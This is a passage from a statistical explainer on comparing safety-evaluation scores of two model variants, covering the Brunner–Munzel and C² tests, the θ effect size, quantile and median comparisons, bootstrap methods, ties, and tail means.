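An example from Oku has five scores in each of two groups, here called A (1, 3, 4, 4, 7) and B (3, 4, 6, 8, 9). We rank each score in the pooled list and again within its own group, then subtract the second rank from the first. Tied scores each get the average of their ranks.

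| | A: 1 | A: 3 | A: 4 | A: 4 | A: 7 | B: 3 | B: 4 | B: 6 | B: 8 | B: 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rank | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2.5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank within variant | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Each difference is the number of the other variant's scores that lie below the given score, with a tie counted as half. B's differences add up to 18.5, which is U, so the estimate of θ is 18.5/25 = 0.74. So far, the calculation is the same as for the Mann–Whitney test.

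The next step is to estimate the variance of that 0.74. Let s_A² be the sample variance of A's five differences and s_B² that of B's five. Here they are 1.325 and 2.2. With n scores from A and m from B, the estimated variance is

s² = s_A²/(nm²) + s_B²/(n²m) = 1.325/125 + 2.2/125 = 0.0282

In Oku's intuitive explanation, a fresh draw replaces one A score and the other scores stay the same. The estimate of θ changes because the new score lies above a different number of B scores, and s_A² measures how much that number varies. Adding up the effects of replacing each of the ten scores in turn gives s². The two terms of s² estimate Var G(A)/n and Var F(B)/m, the main parts of van Dantzig's variance formula, without assuming that the two distributions are identical.

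The test statistic is the distance of the estimate from 1/2, in standard errors:

W = (0.74 − 0.5)/√0.0282 = 1.43

This is a studentized statistic, a difference divided by an estimate of its own standard error. Brunner and Munzel found that comparing W with a normal curve gives too many rejections when the samples are smaller than about 50. They therefore use a t-distribution, which has heavier tails, with the degrees of freedom

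ν = (s_A²/m + s_B²/n)² / [s_A⁴/(m²(n − 1)) + s_B⁴/(n²(m − 1))]

Here ν is 7.5 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.19. The Mann–Whitney test, using the normal approximation and the correction for ties, gives 0.20. The two p-values are close because the samples are the same size and have similar spreads.

The two standard errors can be much further apart. In Example 2, where A is uniform on (−1, 1) and B on (−5, 5), the Mann–Whitney test assumes a standard error of 0.065 for 100 A scores and 25 B scores. The Brunner–Munzel estimate would typically be about 0.093. Its degrees of freedom would be about 24, the same as for the 25 B scores alone, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from them.

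In Brunner and Munzel's simulations, θ was 1/2, each group had at least 10 observations and one variance was up to ten times the other. At a nominal 5% level, the Mann–Whitney test rejected between 2.8% and 12.2% of the time, and the Brunner–Munzel test between 4.6% and 5.7%.

### A confidence interval for θ

The Mann–Whitney variance applies only when the two distributions are identical, in which case θ is 1/2. For this reason, Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022), in *The Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem in Small Samples*, say the test cannot be turned into a confidence interval. The Brunner–Munzel variance also applies at other values of θ, so it can be used to calculate an interval, which is the estimate plus or minus s times a critical value of the t-distribution. For Oku's data, this is 0.74 ± 2.33 × 0.168, or 0.35 to 1.13.

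A probability cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit makes no sense. One remedy is to calculate the interval for the log odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), and convert it back, which gives 0.34 to 0.94. However, an interval calculated this way can include 1/2 when the test rejects θ = 1/2, or exclude 1/2 when the test does not reject it.

An interval shows how uncertain the estimate of θ is. In Brunner and Munzel's example, 14 patients had an active treatment for shoulder pain after keyhole surgery and 11 did not, and all rated their pain from 1 to 5. The estimate of θ was 0.79 in favour of the treatment, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002. The one-sided 95% lower limit was 0.64, so the data are also compatible with a much weaker effect.

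### Small samples

Neubert and Brunner (2007) replaced the t-distribution with a permutation test. The test pools the scores, randomly assigns n of them to A and the rest to B, and recalculates W, including its standard error. It repeats this many times to show how extreme the original W is among the shuffled ones. Trying every possible split is rarely practical, since two groups of 100 have more than 9 × 10⁵⁸ according to Karch, so it is common to use 10,000 random splits instead.

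If the two distributions are identical, every split is equally likely, so the type I error rate is exact at any sample size, as it is for the Mann–Whitney test. The Mann–Whitney test is also a permutation test, but it compares the estimate of θ with its shuffled values without dividing any of them by a standard error. Shuffling mixes the two variants, so the shuffled estimates vary as they would if both variants came from one distribution. When the spreads differ, this variation doesn't match that of the original estimate. Dividing each estimate by its own standard error removes the mismatch in large samples, because the original W and the shuffled ones then approximately follow the same normal curve.

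*Asymptotically valid and exact permutation tests based on two-sample U-statistics* (2016) calls its version of this method the studentized Wilcoxon test and supplies tables of critical values. *Permutation Tests and Confidence Intervals for the Area Under the ROC-Curve*, by Pauly, Asendorf and Konietschke, proves that the shuffled statistics follow the normal curve in large samples even if θ is not 1/2, so the method also gives confidence intervals. *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*, by Chung and Romano (2013), gives a general procedure that can also compare other quantities, including medians.

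*A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem with Compatible Confidence Intervals* (Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner, 2025) introduced the C² test, a newer alternative that needs no shuffling. One of its two changes to the Brunner–Munzel test is to use a variance estimate, s̃², that is correct on average, even with ties. Brunner and Konietschke (2024) derived this estimate in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*.

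The second change concerns samples in which the estimate of θ lands far from 1/2 by chance. The variance of the estimate can never exceed θ(1 − θ)/min(n, m), and this maximum shrinks as θ moves away from 1/2. An extreme estimate therefore tends to come with a small standard error, which makes it look even more significant. The C² test assumes that the true variance is the same fraction of its maximum as the estimated variance is of its own. If θ is 1/2, the maximum is 1/(4 min(n, m)), so s̃² must be divided by 4θ̂(1 − θ̂), where θ̂ is the estimate of θ. The test statistic is then

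C² = 4θ̂(1 − θ̂) · (θ̂ − ½)²/s̃²

The C² test takes its p-value from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Its confidence interval stays between 0 and 1 and always agrees with the test. In an artificial example with groups of 10 and 7 and an estimate of 0.80, the Brunner–Munzel interval is 0.55 to 1.05 and the C² interval is 0.53 to 0.93.

Schüürhuis and colleagues simulated groups of 15 or more, and Oku advises against using the C² test with smaller groups. At stricter significance levels such as 0.5%, which matter when evaluators correct for multiple comparisons, the Brunner–Munzel test produced too many false positives in small samples, while the C² test's false-positive rate stayed close to the nominal level. The two tests had almost the same power.

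The C² test rejected slightly too often in one setting, with small samples on a five-point scale and most values in a single category. Judge scores cluster this way when both variants are usually safe, so the test is least reliable for comparing such variants on a small sample.

Oku repeats a recommendation to use the permutation version for groups smaller than 10. Nowak and colleagues compared several formulas for the variance and the degrees of freedom and found only modest differences between the better formulas. With hundreds of independent scores per variant, the choice among the corrected tests hardly matters.

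It matters a great deal with a handful of training runs. Suppose there are three runs per variant and all of B's averages are higher than all of A's. Every difference between pooled and within-variant rank is then the same within each variant, so the estimated standard error is zero and W is undefined. Software has to substitute some small positive number. With the substitutes that Oku lists, the p-values are:

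| Test | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney, exact | 0.10 |
| Brunner–Munzel, permutation version | 0.10 |
| C² | 0.08 |
| Brunner–Munzel, t-distribution | 0.03 |

The 0.03 depends entirely on the number substituted for zero, so it isn't evidence that three runs are enough. The permutation version has the same minimum p-value as the Mann–Whitney test, because both minimums depend on the number of possible splits.

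### Equal medians can still lead to a rejection

In Example 2, the medians are equal and θ is 1/2, but the Mann–Whitney test rejected between 0.8% and 17% of the time, depending on the sample sizes. A corrected test brings all these rates close to 5%.

In Example 1, where B has the longer lower tail, the medians are equal but θ is 0.40. A normal approximation gives these rejection rates at a nominal 5%:

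| Scores from each variant | Mann–Whitney | Brunner–Munzel |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 40% |
| 100 | 68% | 67% |
| 200 | 93% | 92% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The correction makes almost no difference because the Mann–Whitney variance was only about 4% too small. It also makes almost no difference for Fagerland and Sandvik's skewed gamma distributions. With 1,000 scores from each distribution, the Brunner–Munzel test would still reject equal medians about 40% of the time.

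The correction also doesn't help an evaluator who is worried about spread. In Example 2, with 200 scores from each variant, it lowers the rejection rate from 8.8% to about 5%, as it should when θ = 1/2. This makes the evaluator even less likely to be alerted to B's worst responses.

The corrected tests still assume independent scores, so s² is too small if the scores come from repeated responses to the same prompts and the claim is about prompts in general.

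### Should Brunner–Munzel be the default?

Karch argues that psychologists should use the Brunner–Munzel test whenever they would now use the Mann–Whitney test, but hardly any of them do. He searched for articles from 2015 to 2020 in journals with "psychology" in their names and found 3,350 that mentioned Mann–Whitney and two that mentioned Brunner–Munzel.

Karch argues that researchers usually want to know whether scores tend to be higher in one group, not whether the distributions differ in some unspecified way. Both θ and the median can answer a question about direction, but he prefers θ because comparing medians first reduces each group to a single value. In one of his examples, 40% of a control group do not improve and 60% improve slightly, while 60% of a treated group improve slightly and 40% lose all their symptoms. The median is "slight improvement" in both groups, but θ is 0.82 in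 favour of the treatment.

He then compares the two tests by simulation. When θ was 1/2, the Brunner–Munzel test's rejection rate never exceeded 6% at a nominal 5% level. The Mann–Whitney test's rate fell outside 4% to 6% in about one in six conditions, and it still reached 10.2% at the largest sample size.

The correction reduces power only slightly. Where both tests were valid, their power differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. The Brunner–Munzel test had up to 4 points more power for symmetric distributions, while the Mann–Whitney test had up to 10 points more for skewed distributions with unequal sample sizes. Karch nevertheless advises against checking the data to choose a test, because the check distorts the error rates of the test that follows.

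*Performance of five two-sample location tests for skewed distributions with unequal variances* (2009) applies a different standard to the Mann–Whitney and Brunner–Munzel tests by examining whether their results can serve as evidence about means or medians, which is how researchers often read them. It finds that when distributions are skewed and have unequal variances, the true significance level depends on several factors that interact in complex ways.

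By that standard, the Brunner–Munzel test has little advantage, as Example 1 shows. This doesn't contradict Karch, whose null hypothesis is θ = 1/2. He calls it a misconception that even the Mann–Whitney test is a reasonable test of medians, and he recommends no test for medians because he knows of no thorough independent comparison. His argument supports replacing the Mann–Whitney test when an evaluation is about θ, but it doesn't justify switching tests and still reporting that the median was higher.

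One of Karch's reasons for preferring θ is less convincing. He says it is closer to the individual person than a comparison of medians, and that a patient would want the treatment with the higher chance of a bigger improvement. But θ compares a random treated patient with a different, untreated patient, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular patient would do better with the treatment. In the earlier example, B scored 2 points higher than A on all eight prompts, so a user with any of those prompts would have got a better response from B, but θ was only 36/64, or 0.56.

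### θ as a reported effect size

An evaluation report can include θ with or without a test. The main advantage of θ, which rank tests share, is that it stays the same when the scores are rescaled without changing their order. Such rescaling can alter a comparison of means.

Karch shows the problem with means in the depression trial described earlier, where θ is exactly 1/2. With the four outcomes coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, Welch's t-test gives a p-value above 0.999. Coding "no improvement" as 0 instead of 1 makes the treated group's mean 2.35 against 2.30, and the p-value falls to 0.005. Anyone who averages scores from a judge's five-point scale therefore has to decide how much worse a 1 is than a 2.

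θ avoids this decision by ignoring the size of differences altogether. In another of Karch's examples, a therapy does nothing for 90% of patients and improves the rest by 20 points, while every control patient improves by 1 point. The mean improvement is 2 points with the therapy and 1 without it, but θ is 0.10, strongly in favour of the control. Neither figure is wrong. A reader who saw only one of them would be misled about the other.

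Researchers report θ under several names. Cliff's delta is 2θ − 1, the share of pairs that B wins minus the share that A wins, and runs from −1 to 1. It equals the rank-biserial correlation, and for Oku's ten scores it is 0.48. Karch subtracts in the opposite order, so readers need to check which group a positive value favours. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed θ for comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms and called it "probability of improvement". Readers could misread that name as the share of prompts or tasks on which the new version does better.

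A large sample can make a small effect look impressive if the report gives only the test result. Karch compared how often 14,430 women and 12,199 men had recently felt depressed. The test statistic W was −16, far beyond the usual thresholds, but θ was 0.446, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.45. In pairs of one woman and one man, the woman reported more frequent depression about 55% of the time, with ties split evenly.

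Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, used Cliff's delta to compare how well seven language models write Python classes for artificial exercises and for real projects. For each class, they measured the share of automated tests that the model's code passed. Pass rates were higher on the artificial exercises, with a delta between 0.46 and 0.64 (a θ of 0.73 to 0.82). Because delta doesn't show how large the differences are, they also reported the differences in mean pass rate, which ranged from 44 to 61 percentage points. Safety evaluations could also report the difference in mean scores alongside delta.

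They also followed a convention of labeling a delta below 0.147 in size "negligible". This label can be badly wrong for safety scores. Suppose B's scores follow A's distribution for 90% of responses, but the other 10% are worse than anything A produces. Then θ is 0.45 and delta is −0.10, which counts as negligible under the convention.

### Three variants can beat one another in a circle

Oku's groups x = (1, 6, 8), y = (2, 4, 9) and z = (3, 5, 7) form the cycle described earlier, in which y beats x, z beats y and x beats z. A developer who replaced the current model whenever a candidate had a θ above 1/2 against it could go from x to y to z and back to x, with each replacement appearing to be an improvement.

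Neither more data nor a corrected test removes the circle. If each variant's three possible scores were equally likely, θ would be 5/9 in all three comparisons. With 1,000 scores from each variant, 5/9 is about four standard errors above 1/2, so all three differences would probably be significant under the Brunner–Munzel test.

The means and medians of the same scores don't give a consistent winner either, since all three means are 5 but the medians are 6 for x, 4 for y and 5 for z. A developer can avoid circular rankings by comparing every variant with one fixed set of reference scores, because each variant then has a single θ. However, the ranking depends on the reference the developer chooses. If the reference is all nine scores pooled, x, y and z each have a θ of 1/2. If it is the scores of x alone, y has a θ of 5/9 and z has a θ of 4/9.

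## How can medians and other quantiles be compared directly?

Rank tests compare two variants through θ, so a claim about medians needs a method that compares the medians directly. Subtracting one median from the other is easy, but it is harder to judge how large a difference chance alone could produce. Shuffling the variant labels, the most obvious method, fails when the distributions differ in shape or spread. Bootstrap intervals and studentized tests work better in these cases, and both extend to other quantiles, such as the 5% quantile.

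### Why shuffling the labels fails

A permutation test of medians shuffles scores between the groups and checks how extreme the original difference in medians is compared with the shuffled differences. Chung and Romano show that the test is generally invalid when the medians are equal but the distributions differ, even in very large samples.

The problem comes from the precision of a sample median, which is low where scores are sparse. With n scores, the share that falls below the true median varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Dividing an error in that share by the density f at the median, which is the share of scores per point of the scale there, gives the error in points. If the density is 0.4, an error of 4 percentage points moves the sample median by 0.1 points. The variance of a sample median is therefore about 1/(4nf²).

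Let f and g be the densities of A and B at their common median, and let each variant supply n scores. The difference between the sample medians has variance

(1/4n)(1/f² + 1/g²)

Shuffling mixes the variants, so both shuffled groups have a density of about (f + g)/2 at the median. The variance of the shuffled differences is

2/[n(f + g)²]

The two formulas agree only if f = g. Otherwise the second is smaller, and the test rejects too often. When the samples are the same size, a permutation test of means does not have this problem, but a test of medians still does.

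Chung and Romano simulated two normal distributions with a median of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The density at the median is five times as high in the first distribution (f) as in the second (g), and the true variance of the difference in sample medians is 4.7 times its variance under shuffling. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the formulas give a rejection rate of 22%, and the simulation gave 22.5% with 401 scores per group. A two-sided test would reject about 36% of the time. For a Laplace and an exponential distribution, which had very different shapes but the same density at the median, the rejection rate was 5.0%.

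The remedy is to studentize the difference, as the permutation version of the Brunner–Munzel test does for θ. For the two normal distributions, the one-sided rejection rates at a nominal 5% were:

| Scores from the narrower distribution | Scores from the wider distribution | Difference of medians | Studentized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| 13 | 21 | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| 51 | 101 | 13.2% | 9.5% |
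| 101 | 101 | 23.1% | 6.2% |
| 401 | 401 | 22.5% | 5.3% |

The correction works well with a few hundred scores but hardly helps with 13 and 21, so the test is a poor choice for comparing a small number of training runs. Schlag criticizes it for this reason. His own median test, which he used to reanalyse the economics papers, tries every possible value for the common median. It rules out a value if too many or too few of all the scores lie above it, or if the shares of A's and B's scores above it differ significantly. If it rules out every value, it rejects equal medians.

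Small samples cause less trouble when the spreads are more alike. Ditzhaus, Fried and Pauly (2019) extended the studentized permutation test to any quantile or combination of quantiles in *QANOVA*. They tested it on medians with groups of 10 to 20 and standard deviations that differed by a factor of at most 1.75. With a bootstrap estimate of the standard error, the rejection rate stayed between 3.5% and 6.4%.

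Even the uncorrected shuffling test can be closer to the nominal level than the Mann–Whitney test. *Nonparametric tests aren't a silver bullet...* simulates samples from a lognormal and a normal distribution with the same median and standard deviation. The Mann–Whitney test rejected 20% of the time with 50 values per group and 91% with 500. By the variance formulas above, the rejection rate of a two-sided shuffling test of the medians would level off at about 11% as the samples grow.

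### The bootstrap and quantile regression

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a difference without mixing the variants. Wilcox and Rousselet (2023), in *A Quantile Shift Approach To Main Effects And Interactions*, use the percentile version. For two variants, it has three steps:

1. Draw n scores with replacement from A's n scores, and m from B's m scores.
2. Subtract the median of the first resample from the median of the second.
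3. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the differences.

The middle 95% of the sorted differences form the confidence interval. If P is the share of differences below zero plus half the share equal to zero, the two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of P and 1 − P. Because every resample of A contains only A's scores, the variation between its resampled medians reflects A's own density at the median, and the same is true of B. The same method works for any other quantile.

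Quantile regression also gives the same estimate. It minimizes a weighted sum of absolute errors, whereas ordinary regression minimizes the sum of squared errors. For the 5% quantile, the weight is 0.05 for scores above the fitted value and 0.95 for scores below it. With these weights, the sum is smallest when 5% of scores lie below the fitted value. If the only explanatory variable is an indicator, 0 for A and 1 for B, the intercept is A's sample quantile and the coefficient on the indicator is the difference between the two sample quantiles.

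Quantile regression therefore adds nothing to the estimate in a simple comparison of two variants, but it lets an evaluator include other variables, such as the topic of the prompt. Its standard errors need care in small samples. In simulations by Ditzhaus and colleagues, two standard quantile-regression tests of a main effect on medians rejected between 2.5% and 7.7% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

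### Mood's median test

Mood's median test, an older and simpler method, finds the median of the pooled scores and uses a test of proportions to compare the share of each variant's scores that lie above it. Its usual p-value assumes that the two distributions have the same shape and spread whenever their medians are equal, although textbooks often present it as the natural test for medians.

The pooled median is only an estimate of the common median. If it lands slightly too high, both variants have too few scores above it, but the variant with more scores near the median loses more of them. Bandyopadhyay, Biswas and Dutta (2010), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Tests for the Generalized Behrens-Fisher Problem*, give the resulting variance. If w is A's share of all the scores, the ratio of the true variance to the one the test assumes is

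[wf² + (1 − w)g²] / [wf + (1 − w)g]²

This is the average of the squared densities divided by the square of their average, which is never less than 1. In large samples, Mood's test can therefore reject too often but not too rarely. If f is five times g, the rejection rate is about 10% with equal sample sizes and 14% when a fifth of the scores come from the narrower variant. With equal sample sizes, the rate cannot exceed about 17%.

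Michael Fligner and Steven Rust corrected the test in 1982 by estimating the ratio f/g from how many of each variant's scores fall near the pooled median. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compared this version with a corrected rank test, using 20 values per group. When the medians were equal but one distribution had twice the spread of the other, the corrected median test rejected between 4.8% and 5.3% of the time. The rank test's rejection rate rose to 10.5% for the most skewed distributions, because θ was no longer 1/2.

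The median test usually has less power than the rank test, because it uses only which side of the pooled median each score lies on. In one setting, the two distributions differed only by a shift equal to the distance between the median and the 70% quantile. For uniform distributions, the median test detected the shift 38% of the time and the rank test detected it 65% of the time. For roughly normal distributions, the rates were 39% and 47%. The median test had more power only for a distribution with extremely heavy tails, where the rates were 40% and 30%.

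### The shift function

A comparison of medians would find no difference in Example 1, where B has the longer lower tail. The shift function compares all the quantiles by plotting the difference between B's quantile and A's at every level from 0% to 100%. A horizontal line means that the two distributions differ only by a location shift. For Example 1, some of the values are:

| Quantile | A | B | B − A |
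|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.9 | −4.5 | −3.6 |
| 25% | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| 40% | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The curve rises in a straight line from −4 at the bottom to 0 at the median and stays at 0 above it. This shows that the worse half of B's scores is worse than A's and the better half is the same, while the θ of 0.40 shows only that A tends to score higher. In Example 2, where B is wider in both directions, the line keeps rising to +4 at the top.

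Researchers often draw the curve at the nine deciles (the 10%, 20%, ..., 90% quantiles), with a confidence interval at each. If nine 95% intervals were independent, at least one would wrongly exclude zero 37% of the time. Errors at neighbouring quantiles tend to occur together, and Wilcox and Rousselet found an overall rate of about half that. Goldman and Kaplan (2017) report in *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* that the rate can reach 30% with many more quantiles.

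Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all of them contain the true differences 95% of the time. *Age-related delay in information accrual for faces* uses nine such intervals to compare older and younger people. Suppose each variant in Example 1 has 200 scores. At the 40% quantile, an ordinary 95% interval would typically run from about −1.5 to −0.1, which excludes zero. With a Bonferroni correction for nine deciles, it would run from −1.8 to 0.2, which includes zero. At the 10% quantile, where the true difference is −3.2, the corrected interval would run from −3.8 to −2.6, which still excludes zero.

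Bonferroni is stricter than necessary for correlated quantiles. Wilcox and Rousselet prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. The method does not guarantee a limit on the chance of at least one false finding, but that chance stayed below 5% in their simulations of four groups.

Other methods compare all quantiles at once. *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes* (2016) starts with a confidence band for each variant's distribution function, which gives the share of scores at or below each value. Inverting these bands gives bands for the quantiles, and subtracting one variant's quantile band from the other's gives a band for the difference. If each variant's band has 97.5% coverage, both bands contain the true functions at least 95% of the time.

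The choice of band matters for safety because some bands are very wide in the tails. One such band comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distribution functions. Goldman and Kaplan used this test to check whether 20 values came from a uniform distribution on (0, 1). Five of the values were above one million, and any one of them would disprove the hypothesis, but the p-value was 0.14. With 200,000 values, of which 500 were above one million, it was 0.16. Their own method spreads its sensitivity evenly over the distribution. For two samples, it tests whether the variants have equal shares below each score, which is slightly different from testing whether their quantiles are equal.

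An ordinary 95% interval is suitable only if the quantile, like the benchmark, was chosen before seeing the data. A quantile chosen afterward needs a simultaneous interval or a fresh set of scores.

### How many scores a quantile needs

You can compute a confidence interval for one variant's quantile from the sorted scores alone, without estimating a density. Suppose there are 200 independent scores from a continuous distribution. The number below the true median follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 200 fair coin tosses, and it is between 86 and 114, inclusive, with probability 96%. When it is in that range, the 86th lowest score is below the median and the 115th is above it. The interval between those two scores is therefore a 96% confidence interval for the median, whatever the distribution's shape.

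On average, 10 scores fall below the 5% quantile, and the number is between 4 and 16 with probability 97%. The confidence interval therefore runs from the 4th lowest score to the 17th. It spans fewer ranks than the interval for the median, but scores are usually further apart in a tail. For a normal distribution, the interval would typically be about 0.68 standard deviations wide, compared with 0.36 for the median.

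For very low quantiles, there may be no such interval. The lower limit has to be one of the observed scores, so at least one score must fall below the true quantile. All n scores lie above the 1% quantile with probability 0.99ⁿ. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end, and 0.99ⁿ drops below 2.5% only when n reaches 368. Even then, the interval runs from the worst score to the ninth worst.

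Comparing two variants takes far more data. The last column below gives the number of scores per variant that would detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in 80% of comparisons, for two normal distributions with the same spread and a two-sided 5% test:

| Quantile | Fewest scores for a 95% interval | Scores per variant to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (median) | 6 | 270 |
| 10% | 36 | 510 |
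| 5% | 72 | 780 |
| 1% | 368 | 2,430 |

A t-test would need about 175 scores per variant to detect the same difference in means. These figures come from the large-sample standard error of a quantile, √(p(1 − p)/n)/f, where p is the quantile's level, n is the number of scores, and f is the density at that quantile. The standard error usually grows towards the tail because the density falls faster than √(p(1 − p)). In a worked example from *Two-sample inference for sequence-derived feature distributions from deep sequencing data* (2026), the standard error of the difference between two groups is 0.14 at the 5% quantile and 0.32 at the 1% quantile.

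A quantile in the tail can be easier to measure than one nearer the middle. In Example 1, the lower half of B's scores is evenly spread, so the density is 0.1 throughout. With 200 scores per variant, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16 at the 5% quantile and 0.31 at the 25% quantile. The difference at the 5% quantile is also so large (−3.6) that it would be obvious with far fewer scores.

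### Ties, ceilings and gaps

The methods above assume a smooth distribution with a positive density at the quantile, but judge scores on a five-point scale have no density. In the earlier example, 60% of A's responses and 90% of B's scored 5, the rest scored 4, and both medians were 5. With 1,000 scores per variant, practically every bootstrap resample would also have a median of 5, and the interval for the difference in medians would run from 0 to 0. Mood's test can't distinguish the variants either if it counts only scores above the pooled median, because no response scores above 5.

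A worse problem arises when about half the scores lie at or below one value. Jentsch and Leucht (2014), in *Bootstrapping Sample Quantiles of Discrete Data*, illustrate it with a fair coin. Suppose each of a variant's responses is equally likely to score 4 or 5. However many responses are sampled, the sample median is 4 about half the time and 5 the rest of the time. The bootstrap does not measure this uncertainty reliably. In large samples, the share of resamples with a median of 4 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so a median of 4 might look almost certain in one evaluation and a median of 5 almost certain in a repetition.

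Jentsch and Leucht examine two remedies. The first is to draw smaller resamples, for instance 464 scores from a sample of 10,000. This reproduces the distribution of the sample median correctly, but fails for the difference between the sample median and the true one. The second is to replace ordinary quantiles with mid-quantiles, which interpolate between the possible scores. Each score gets a position equal to the share of responses below it plus half the share at it. For A in the example with 60% and 40%, the positions are 0.2 for a score of 4 and 0.7 for a score of 5, so the mid-median, at position 0.5, is 4.6. For B it is 4.9. The mid-medians reflect the improvement, although with only two adjacent scores they equal the means.

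Wilcox and Rousselet recommend the Harrell–Davis estimator for tied data. It takes a weighted average of all the sorted scores, with the largest weights near the chosen quantile. In their simulations, it kept error rates closer to the nominal level than an ordinary quantile estimate did. But the simulated discrete distributions had ten or more possible values and no group was larger than 100, so the results may not carry over to a judge that gives most responses a 5. The estimator also doesn't give a stable median for a variant that scores 4 and 5 equally often. Even in a large sample, the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5.

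Continuous scores can cause similar trouble. In *Bootstrapping sample quantiles in non-regular cases*, Knight (1998) shows that the bootstrap generally fails for a quantile where the distribution function has no derivative. B in Example 1 is such a case, because its density jumps from 0.1 just below the median to 0.5 just above it. B's true median is 0, but its sample median strays about five times as far below 0 as above it, and averages about −0.11 with 200 scores. The 5% and 25% quantiles are unaffected because the density is constant around them.

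A gap in the scores is worse than a jump, because the median's standard error formula divides by the density at the median, which is close to zero in or beside a gap. This can happen if a variant refuses half of a set of harmful requests and fully complies with the rest, since its scores may then form two peaks with nothing between them. When scores are tied, have a ceiling or form two peaks, it is safer to compare the shares of responses below a few thresholds chosen in advance, since a share has a well-defined standard error whatever the distribution looks like.

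### Resampling prompts

The binomial argument and the simple bootstrap both treat scores as independent. For a claim about prompts in general, the bootstrap should instead draw whole prompts with replacement and keep all the responses to each prompt together. When both variants answer the same prompts, each drawn prompt should include both variants' responses. For a claim about training procedures, the bootstrap must also resample training runs, as in the Multi-Bootstrap.

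Psychologists also use the hierarchical shift function for repeated measurements. In *The relationship between self, value-based reward, and emotion prioritisation effects*, this method calculates each participant's quantiles in each condition, subtracts one condition's quantiles from the other's, and tests the differences across participants. Prompts could take the place of participants. The method accounts for the grouping of the scores, but it measures something different from a comparison of pooled quantiles.

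Suppose A scores 0 on every response to one prompt in ten and 100 on every response to the others, while B scores 0 on 10% of its responses to every prompt and 100 on the rest. The pooled distributions are identical, so the ordinary shift function is zero everywhere. Within prompts, A's 5% quantile is 100 for nine prompts out of ten and B's is 0 for all of them, so the average difference (B minus A) is −90. The pooled comparison shows how often bad responses occur over the whole set of prompts, while the within-prompt comparison shows whether a user who repeats a request will eventually get one. The within-prompt comparison needs many responses per prompt, because with 20 responses the 5% quantile is the worst one or close to it.

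## Should a safety comparison rest on the typical score, the average or the worst scores?

The answer depends on the decision, because different summaries of the same scores can favour different variants. In an earlier example, variant A scored 5 on 90 of its 100 responses and 1 on the other ten, while variant B scored 5 on 60 and 4 on 40:

| Quantity | Decision it serves | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
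| Median | What is a typical response like? | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Mean | How much harm will all the responses do in total? | 4.6 | 4.6 | Neither |
| θ | Which variant wins a head-to-head comparison? | 0.63 | 0.37 | A |
| Share scoring 3 or below | How often does a defined failure occur? | 10% | 0% | B |
| Tail mean, worst 10% | How bad are the severe failures? | 1 | 4 | B |

### The case for and against each quantity

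The median suits questions about ordinary use, such as whether people usually get a polite and relevant answer, and a few grading errors hardly change it. But nearly half the responses can become much worse without changing the median, so it is a poor basis for most safety decisions.

The mean suits decisions about total harm, which is the average harm per response times the number of responses. But the mean score reflects total harm only if the steps on the scale are proportional to real harm. On the five-point scale, A and B both fall short of 5 by an average of 0.4. If a response scoring 4 does one unit of harm and a response scoring 1 does 100, A does an average of 10 units of harm per response and B does 0.4.

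θ needs only an order and suits a choice between two responses shown side by side, but it ignores the size of each win, which is usually a weakness for safety.

A threshold rate is easy to explain and is the natural choice if a developer can define a failure in advance, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon. But it treats all failures as equally bad, and the result can depend on the threshold, as it did for consistency training. If any score below 5 counted as a failure, A would fail 10% of the time and B 40%.

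The mean of a score between 0 and 1 equals the threshold rate, the share of responses above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact. On a five-point scale, the mean is 1 plus the shares scoring at least 2, at least 3, at least 4 and 5. For A this is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9, and for B it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6. Both add up to 4.6, because B's share is 0.3 lower at the highest threshold and 0.1 higher at each of the other three.

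The tail mean measures how bad the most severe failures are. Like the mean, it needs a meaningful scale. It ignores everything outside the tail. A variant that refuses every request could also get a perfect tail mean while being useless.

### Calculating a tail mean

The tail mean is the average of the worst x% of scores, for a chosen x. In finance, it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). In Example 1, where B has the longer lower tail, A's worst 10% of scores are spread evenly between −1 and −0.8, so their average is −0.9. B's are spread evenly between −5 and −4, so their average is −4.5, although A and B both have a median of 0.

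These tail means equal the 5% quantiles because the scores in each tail are evenly spread. The two measures differ when the tail has extreme values. If B's worst 2% of scores fell to −100, its 5% quantile would still be −4.5, but its tail mean would drop to −23.5.

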